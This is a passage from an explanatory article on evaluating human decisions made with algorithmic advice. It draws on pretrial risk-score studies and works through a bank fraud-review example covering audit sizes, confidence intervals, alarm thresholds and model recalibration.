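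Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but that study compared judges and algorithm at the same release rate, so it may not contradict these findings. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36.5% and the judge imposed it in 25.2%. The PSA may have done badly because its cut-off was too strict, even if it ranked defendants reasonably well. The same problem would arise if the bank compared rules that used different numbers of reviews.

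Comparing results before and after a court adopts the PSA is even less reliable. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues) describes several such studies with conflicting results. In one, missed court dates fell from 30% to 24%, but in another they rose over the long term. Some of the courts introduced other reforms at the same time.

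### When the answer depends on the costs

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger trial in Utah with 9,855 first arrests. Judges there decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the police officers' accounts. The researchers could therefore plausibly assume that no hidden information had influenced the judges, which let them estimate the results of decisions that nobody had made and evaluate the PSA alone without bounds.

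An ordinary risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released. It can't distinguish people who would offend only without cash bail from people who would offend either way. Imai and colleagues also consider people who would offend only if the judge imposed bail, and people who wouldn't offend either way. Their method assigns a value to each decision for each type of person. For example, it can add a penalty for imposing bail on someone who wouldn't have offended if released.

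Judges in Utah were harsher than the PSA's recommendations, unlike those in Dane County, who were more lenient. Seeing the PSA made the Utah judges somewhat more lenient. Whether this was an improvement depended on how the researchers weighted the possible harms. The more weight they gave to the harm of cash bail itself, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better. For some combinations of weights, the data did not show that either system was better. An organisation should therefore set its weights before it sees the results, and report how far they could change before another rule would be better.

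The $90 loss that the bank assigns to an approved fraud has the same weakness as a risk score. Suppose 30% of the criminals whose payments the bank blocks succeed with another of its cards. Blocking a fraud then prevents an average loss of only $63, and the decision boundary moves from a 10% chance of fraud to about 14%.

Both trials had judges decide some cases with the PSA and others without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomising case by case can give biased results if people change with experience. An analyst who has learned to rely on the model may do worse on payments where its answer is hidden, which makes the model look more helpful than it is. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes.

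Their alternative is to randomise people. Some always see the algorithm's advice, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at different times. This design separates the effect of first seeing the advice from the effect of getting used to it, and shows whether people's own skills suffer when it is taken away. With only ten analysts, the bank would get wide intervals from it, but could still look for such changes by comparing early and late results within its case-by-case test.

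### How large an audit should be

Once the rule is in use, the bank needs to keep checking the payments that nobody reviews. Suppose it investigates 100 randomly chosen automated decisions and finds 3 errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a confidence interval of about 1.0% to 8.5%. The bank still couldn't tell whether the rate was below 5%, and the checks would have used half of a day's 200 reviews.

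In the four-group example, taking 100 reviews away from group B would cost 10 units. About 7% of the unreviewed payments would be wrong, so correcting the errors that an accurate audit found would recover about 7 units, provided that the bank found them in time. The bank can spread the cost by auditing 20 payments a day, a tenth of its capacity. If the observed error rate stays at 3%, the interval narrows as follows:

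| Audited payments | Days at 20 a day | Errors | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 400 | 20 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 2.3% to 3.8% |

The right sample size depends on what the bank would do differently after seeing the result. In group C, for instance, the AI's error rate is about 20%, but the original interval of 8% to 40% is too wide to rule out large gains from review. Analysts err on 18% of these payments, so reviewing them would beat reviewing group B only if the AI's rate were above 28%. If 200 checks found 40 errors, the interval would be 15% to 26%, which is entirely below that threshold, and the bank could leave group C to the AI. Taking those 200 reviews from group B would cause a one-time loss of at most 20 units. If the true error rate turned out to be 32%, the bank could recover that loss within four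 days by changing its allocation.

An audit also has to be more accurate than an ordinary review, because analysts' mistakes would count as the AI's. In group A, these mistakes would raise the AI's apparent error rate from 2% to about 5.8% if the errors are independent. Auditors should phone the cardholder or wait for complaints, so each check may take longer than a normal review. The bank should plan its audit in hours of work and not assume that 20 checks take as long as 20 reviews.

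### When to recalibrate

The bank should decide in advance how many audit errors will trigger action. Suppose the normal error rate is 3% and the bank wants to notice if it doubles. With 100 audited payments a month, it could set the alarm at 7 or more errors, which would occur by chance in about 3% of normal months. But if the error rate doubled to 6%, the alarm would go off only 39% of the time. With 400 payments and an alarm at 19 or more errors, false alarms would occur in about 4% of normal months, and the bank would detect a doubling about 88% of the time.

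A 4% monthly chance of a false alarm means about a 39% chance of at least one over a year. A sensible response to the first alarm is therefore a larger audit of the groups where the errors occurred. In the meantime, the bank can send more payments from those groups to analysts, as long as the added reviews are worth more than the ones they replace.

Some changes justify new checks before any errors appear. The most obvious is a new version of the model, since old labels describe the previous version's decisions. Others are a sudden increase in payments from unfamiliar merchants and a change in what analysts can see or whom they can phone. A jump in how often analysts override the AI also deserves investigation, although the analysts could have changed rather than the AI.

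The right fix depends on the kind of failure. If the AI's scores still rank payments correctly but overstate its accuracy, recalibrating them with recent labels may be enough. If the AI has become more accurate on lower-scoring payments than on higher-scoring ones, standard recalibration methods such as Platt scaling won't help, because they preserve the order of the scores. The bank then needs to give the model new information or use a different measure of uncertainty. If the AI's accuracy hasn't changed but analysts are making more mistakes, the bank should update the estimated gains from review and leave the AI's scores unchanged.
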